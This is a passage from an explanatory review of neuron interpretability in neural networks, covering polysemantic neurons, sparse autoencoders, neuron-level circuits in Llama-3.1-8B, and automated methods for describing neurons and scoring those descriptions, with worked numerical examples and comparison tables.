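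- If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly for A. For the other three properties it has to guess among three words, which gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × 1.10 = 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so even a network forced to use very few neurons at a time may not develop neurons with a single meaning. This kind of polysemantic neuron is not an example of superposition, because the later layers cannot recover whether the text had property A or B.

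### How many neurons hold a feature?

If several polysemantic neurons share a feature, a probe may recover it by combining their activations. In the toy network, neuron 1 responds equally to a cat and a car, but 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2 is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for either of the other two features.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such combinations in the Pythia language models using sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. A neuron is a good indicator of a feature by itself if a probe does well using only that neuron. If the probe needs several, the information is probably spread over a group. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, many neurons were polysemantic, but a concept could be recovered cleanly from small combinations of them.

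Gurnee and colleagues gave many examples of polysemantic neurons in early layers. They also studied "context neurons", which seem to be dedicated to one kind of text. The same model can therefore contain both neurons that respond to one thing and neurons that respond to several. Like other probes, the ones they used need labels and don't show whether the model uses the combinations of neurons they find.

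### Replacing neurons with learned directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it learns to describe a layer's activations *x* as a sum of directions *d*, each multiplied by the activation *f* of one learned feature:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

It works as follows:

1. An encoder computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations for each learned feature, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The result is the feature's activation.
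2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, along with the constants *b*, to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at a time.

The toy network shows why the penalty favours useful directions. A cat produces the neuron activations (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder's directions are the neurons themselves, it needs two active features with a total activation of 1.37. If it has learned the cat direction, it needs only one, with an activation of 1. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, but the penalty is lower in the second.

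Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron responds this way. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction. When the researchers set the feature to a high value, the model wrote Arabic script after a list of numbers.

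To compare features and neurons more generally, one of the researchers scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. The scores reflected how well an explanation fitted both the activations and the words that the feature or neuron promotes. To avoid relying on top examples, the researchers divided each activation range into 11 intervals and scored intervals separately, 412 in total from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

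They also had the language model Claude write an explanation of each feature and neuron, then use that explanation to pick out the words that the feature or neuron promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference is large, but the comparison has limits. There were eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature can cover a narrower range of inputs, which makes it easier to describe. The researchers also left out 460 features that were never or almost never active. The remaining features could still be misleading at low activations. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5.

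The features also describe the layer incompletely. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased the model's loss 21% as much as removing the layer would. An autoencoder with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%, but it gave investigators 256 features to read for every neuron.

### The case for returning to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became a standard way of studying language models, but they have attracted a good deal of criticism. Arora and colleagues cite several problems:

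- The reconstruction is imperfect, and the part it leaves out is hard to interpret.
- One feature may split into many narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. One of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.
- A specific feature may absorb part of a general one, which then fails to fire where it should.
- Training an autoencoder takes extra computation, especially if researchers want to follow a model throughout its training.
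- Methods that learn from labelled examples often do better at practical tasks, such as steering a model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They instead used the larger set of neurons inside each layer, where an activation function acts on each one. They then looked in Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, which are sets of connected units that are enough to produce a behaviour. They tested whether the model chose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

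They measured a circuit in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average, and it should be close to zero. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 when everything is set to its average, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit set to its average, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

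Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of layer outputs. When the researchers chose units by integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each unit's influence, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With a newer method called RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

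Arora and colleagues tested whether such circuits are readable by asking the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, with roles such as representing Texas or making the model name a capital. For five of the six, changing the group's activations altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in the capital group could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

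These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have recognisable roles, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 may be much harder to interpret. A circuit can also be small and still consist of polysemantic neurons. The agreement test measured how many units a computation needs, while Bricken and colleagues measured how readable individual units are.

Shilov and colleagues provide some evidence beyond hand-picked tasks. Their automated search found small groups of neurons that could account for part of the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts. A random baseline reached 3%, so chance could account for some of that coverage. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so single neurons can be critical. However, each run of the search assigned a neuron to only one group, even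 though it might take part in several computations, so the results don't rule out polysemantic neurons.

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because researchers have misunderstood what they do. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. They also describe a set of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that performs addition both in ordinary sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. Someone who saw only the texts that activate these neurons might think the topics were unrelated, even though the neurons perform addition in all of them.

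Other researchers still see polysemanticity as a basic obstacle. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe it as widespread and argue that methods that give each neuron one explanation cannot capture it faithfully. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, defend the general approach behind sparse autoencoders. They propose using sparse coding to separate features in superposition, then testing with people whether the results match human concepts.

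It may also be possible to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Bricken and colleagues had instead limited how many neurons could be active. In the weight-sparse models, circuits for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them. But making the weights sparser made the models less capable.

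## Describing neurons automatically and scoring the descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert spent six hours describing 100 neurons by hand, or 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, describing the 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one person more than 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Scoring neurons against a fixed list of concepts is faster, but it can only find concepts on the list. Sparse autoencoders have made the task larger. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one public collection covering two mid-sized models has tens of millions of features to explain.

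Researchers therefore developed methods that choose or write the descriptions automatically, but someone then has to check whether the descriptions are right.

### Captions, matching and ranking for vision neurons

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) identify MILAN as the first method to generate descriptions of vision neurons with a language model. Its developers, Hernandez and colleagues, trained a small captioning network on human-written descriptions. The network produces a free-form phrase, so it isn't limited to a list of labels, but its only input is the images that most activate the neuron.

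CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The user supplies unlabelled pictures and a list of candidate phrases. CLIP scores every picture against every phrase, and the method picks the phrase whose scores best follow the neuron's activations. Here is an invented example:

| Picture | Neuron's activation | Match with "dog" | Match with "lawn" |
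|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dog on a sofa | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Empty lawn | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CLIP-Dissect uses its own measure of fit, but a simple correlation illustrates the idea. The correlation is 0.97 for "dog" and 0.24 for "lawn", so the method would choose "dog".

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, object that such methods rely on a second network that is itself hard to explain. Their method, INVERT, instead uses human labels for whole images, so it doesn't need the marked pixels that Network Dissection requires. It measures how well a neuron separates images that have a label from images that don't, using a score called AUC. Among all possible pairs of one image with the label and one without, AUC is the share in which the labelled image has the higher activation, and 0.5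 is chance.

Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three dog pictures and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for three pictures without dogs. The dog picture produces the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.89. INVERT also tests whether a score could easily arise by chance, and it can combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, as Mu and Andreas did.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In three image classifiers, it found the right label for 73% to 87% of the neurons, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. The two methods tied on one segmentation network, and INVERT led by 99% to 95% on another.

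When labels are rare, AUC can score a label that is too specific almost as highly as the right one. If a neuron outputs 1 for five dogs and five cats and 0 for 990 other pictures, the right label, "pet", scores 1, but "dog" scores 0.995, because only the five cats lower its score. In the tests that removed or added labels at random, Oikarinen and colleagues found that INVERT's version of AUC is biased towards labels that are too specific.

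The INVERT paper notes the same tendency, and the method lets users set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one neuron, the best unrestricted formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When a label had to cover at least 1% of the images, the formula became "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", and the AUC fell to 0.82. So the user still has to decide how broad a description should be.

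Two later methods use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) has pre-trained models write a detailed description from the top-activating images. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, MAIA starts with a question about a neuron, proposes inputs to test, examines the activations and then plans further experiments. It can also generate or edit images, for example to test whether a "dog" neuron still fires after the dog is removed.

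### One language model explains another

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied GPT-4 to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts with the neuron's activation for each token, and ask for a short explanation.
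2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and a text, and have it predict the activation for each token. This is called simulation.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Take the sentence "We fly to Lisbon on Friday" and two possible explanations of an invented neuron:

| | We | fly | to | Lisbon | on | Friday | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
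| Actual activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "words about travel" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

"Days of the week" scores much higher, although it doesn't account for the weaker response to "Lisbon". The real score is calculated the same way, but it combines several texts.

Bills and colleagues published an explanation and a score for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Most of those neurons, however, were not very interesting. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151.

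GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose with more capable explainer models and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples. Bau Lab notes that scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. These results are for 2023 models, and later explainers did better.

### False positives and false negatives

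Precision and recall, the measures from the "pet" example, also apply to text. False positives, where a text fits the description but the neuron doesn't fire, lower precision. False negatives, where the neuron fires but the text doesn't fit the description, lower recall.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, and "'stop' after 'don't'" has the reverse.

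Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured false positives and false negatives in GPT-4's explanations. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. To find false negatives, they searched a large text collection for passages that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fitted the explanation.

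Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the texts that fitted an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and half the texts that activated it didn't fit the explanation. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not for "Thursday".

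The test is stricter than OpenAI's original claim in one respect, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while the claim concerned only the strongest activations. Some of the false negatives may be weak responses, like the one to "Lisbon". But someone using the label to predict the neuron's behaviour would still get those cases wrong.

The correlation score and F1 were almost unrelated among these neurons (a correlation of −0.1), partly because all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to compare. Even so, choosing only the highest-scoring of these explanations would not have avoided the errors.

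### How top examples inflate a score

The correlation score misses many false positives because Bills and colleagues tested each neuron on ten texts, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only for "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is 0.5%, and the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

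Testing only on top-activating inputs, as in the rater study for *Network Dissection*, cannot reveal false positives. Adding random texts rules out very broad labels, such as "English text", but not labels that are wrong only about rare words.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of this sampling. In their test with added labels, the correlation computed over all inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons, as it should. When half the inputs came from the top activations and half were chosen at random, it fell for only 60%. On neurons with known descriptions, the mixed sampling reduced correlation's score from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below recall's score.

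Several of the descriptions are also too vague to test properly. Huang and colleagues quote one that reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire for a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The researchers suggest that it might be better to write the descriptions in a programming language than in English.

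### Do the descriptions predict what a neuron does?

OpenAI acknowledges that its explanations don't cover a neuron's effect on the model. A neuron that fires at full stops, for example, could make the model more likely to capitalise the next word, or it could help the model count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

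On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random neurons, and they did better than random only for numbers. Neurons chosen directly by how closely their activations followed the concept had far more effect, so much of the failure comes from the explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

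That is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. Arora and colleagues later found such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about state capitals, so the earlier result may not hold for other models and tasks.

### Transluce's descriptions and a human expert

By 2024, better descriptions had become cheap. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each, or $21,000 in total. These neurons can have negative or positive activations, so the team produced separate descriptions for each neuron's highest and lowest values.

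The main improvement was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini generated 25 for each case, and a small model trained to simulate activations scored them. For one neuron, an early version of the explainer generated "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28. A third description, word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond to the spelling of "stable" rather than its meaning, which the first description captured.

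On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those of a human expert scored 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on similar automated descriptions, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automated description still scored higher for 65 neurons.

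The comparison also favours the machine because it chose from 25 attempts, while the expert wrote about three per neuron. The expert, who was one of the researchers, could revise these after seeing the scores. In the researchers' tests, more attempts raised the best score, so a person with more time might close the gap.

The scores also barely measure false positives, because each scoring set had 20 top-activating texts and only five random ones, an even larger share of top examples than Bills and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover a neuron's full range. When they used the descriptions to explore the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that steering a model requires more precise descriptions.

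### Which methods describe vision neurons best?

For vision neurons, the most careful comparison so far uses people to check descriptions across the whole range of activations. The obvious method, asking raters whether each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images fits a description and correlating their answers with the neuron's activations, would cost about $600 per description with three raters per image. Also, if a concept appears in 50 of the images and raters are wrong 13% of the time, there would be about 6,500 wrong "yes" answers and only about 44 correct ones.

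*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* introduced two solutions. The first is to show raters mainly images that are likely to affect the correlation, as estimated from the neuron's activation and SigLIP, an image-text model. The calculation then gives these images less weight because they are overrepresented. The second is to combine the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present. In the final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the cost was about $2.20 per description.

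The study covered 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives average correlations for descriptions with a single concept or phrase. The first two columns come from an automated test in the 2025 version that used SigLIP instead of human raters. The last two columns average the 2026 human results over both networks.

| Method | Automated, ResNet-50 | Automated, transformer | Raters and SigLIP | Raters' answers alone |
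|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) leads in every column. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, although here it was limited to one concept. The researchers think it scores highest because it is the only one of the five methods in the final comparison that tries to fit all of a neuron's activations. MAIA and DnD concentrate on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific. The quality of their descriptions also varies more from neuron to neuron.

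However, the version of Linear Explanations in the table uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so it has an advantage in any score that also relies on SigLIP. When the researchers combined the raters' answers without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network. Some of the researchers also developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD.

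A separate test gives some support to the ranking. The researchers used the descriptions to find neurons in the ResNet-50 that could recognise categories from other datasets. On CIFAR-10's ten categories, the chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for DnD. On scene categories, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect scored almost the same.

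All the correlations are low. Even 0.21 means that a description accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation, though raters' mistakes also reduce the figure. Descriptions with several concepts do better. Linear Explanations reached 0.38 with four or five concepts on the ResNet-50 in the automated test. The ranking could differ for other networks or features, because Network Dissection's labels suit scene networks better than ImageNet classifiers, and MAIA and DnD may do better on sparse autoencoder features, whose top examples are more representative. The study included no human-written descriptions, so it doesn't show how the leading methods compare with people.

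### Several descriptions, and tests on new inputs

Methods from 2026 are meant to fix some of these faults. NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues propose for polysemantic neurons, splits a broad first explanation into separate meanings and revises each one according to how the neuron responds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks a label by constructing new inputs that fit it and measuring whether the neuron fires.

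Tests on constructed inputs expose false positives well but can miss false negatives. If a neuron responds to all cats and the label is "black cat", every generated picture of a black cat will activate it and the label will look perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such tests alone.

A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on descriptions reflect how well the explainer and the scoring procedure work, as well as how interpretable the unit is. In Transluce's human comparison, the expert and the automated system tended to describe the same neurons poorly, which suggests that some neurons are harder to describe. But the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions, so the difficulty could also lie in predicting activations from a correct description.
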